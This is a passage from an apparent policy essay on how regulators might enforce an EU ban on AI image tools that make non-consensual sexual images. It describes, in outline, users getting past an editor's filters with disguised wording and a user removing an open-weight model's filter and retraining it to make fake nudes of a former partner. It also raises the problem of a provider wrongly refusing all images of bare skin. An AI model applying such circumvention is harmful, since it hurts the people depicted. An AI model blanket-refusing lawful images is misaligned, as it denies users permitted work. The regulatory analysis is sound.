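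An inspector could decide this case using three kinds of evidence. Running the same disguised requests on the editor and its main rivals would show whether the editor's safeguards match the state of the art. The provider's records would show when users first reported the trick and how long the provider took to respond. The inspector could also test synonyms and other variations on the reported wording, because blocking only the reported phrase would not correct the misuse.

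The recital protects swimwear, medical images and much nude art from the ban, but the provider might still block every picture of bare skin. A limit on wrongful refusals, like the one in China's standard, would discourage that.

#### An open-weight model altered by its user

A company removes nude pictures from an image model's training data and adds an output filter. It then publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and change the model. A user downloads it, switches off the filter, trains the model further on nude pictures and uses it to make fake nude images of his former partner.

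The company's liability depends on whether a user made a "significant technical modification" to its model. If the original model could already make convincing nudes and the user only had to delete one line of code, the modification was trivial and the company's safeguards were weak. If the user needed several days of training and a collection of new pictures, he contributed more to the result than the company did.

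Many real cases would fall between these two. A skilled person may spend a week making an add-on that lets the model generate nudes, a significant modification that thousands of others may then make trivially by installing it with two clicks. If an authority can find whoever distributes the altered system, it could treat them as the provider of a new system whose intended purpose is forbidden. It would still have to decide whether the original company should have foreseen the add-on.

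The authority could help settle this by giving 20 people with no programming experience the original model, an internet connection and one hour, and counting how many get it to produce a nude of a consenting volunteer. A legislature could write the same test into law: "A modification is not significant if an ordinary user can complete it within an hour with publicly available tools."

Correction is difficult because downloaded copies would keep working even if the company published a safer version and asked websites to remove the add-on. Recital 12 therefore requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the company released the model. For open models, most of the useful work has to happen before release, so a regulator should look most closely at the training data and at tests in which experts try to undo the safeguards.

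#### Guidance still to come

The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers had to comply before final guidelines existed. Late guidance was one reason the EU delayed the high-risk duties, but it let this ban start on time. That difference is defensible because the maker of a dedicated undressing app doesn't need guidelines to know that the ban applies to it, and each month of delay would have produced more victims. General image services and publishers of open models have a better claim to leniency until the Commission explains what "reliably", "reproducible" and "significant" mean, unless they ignore misuse that people have reported to them.
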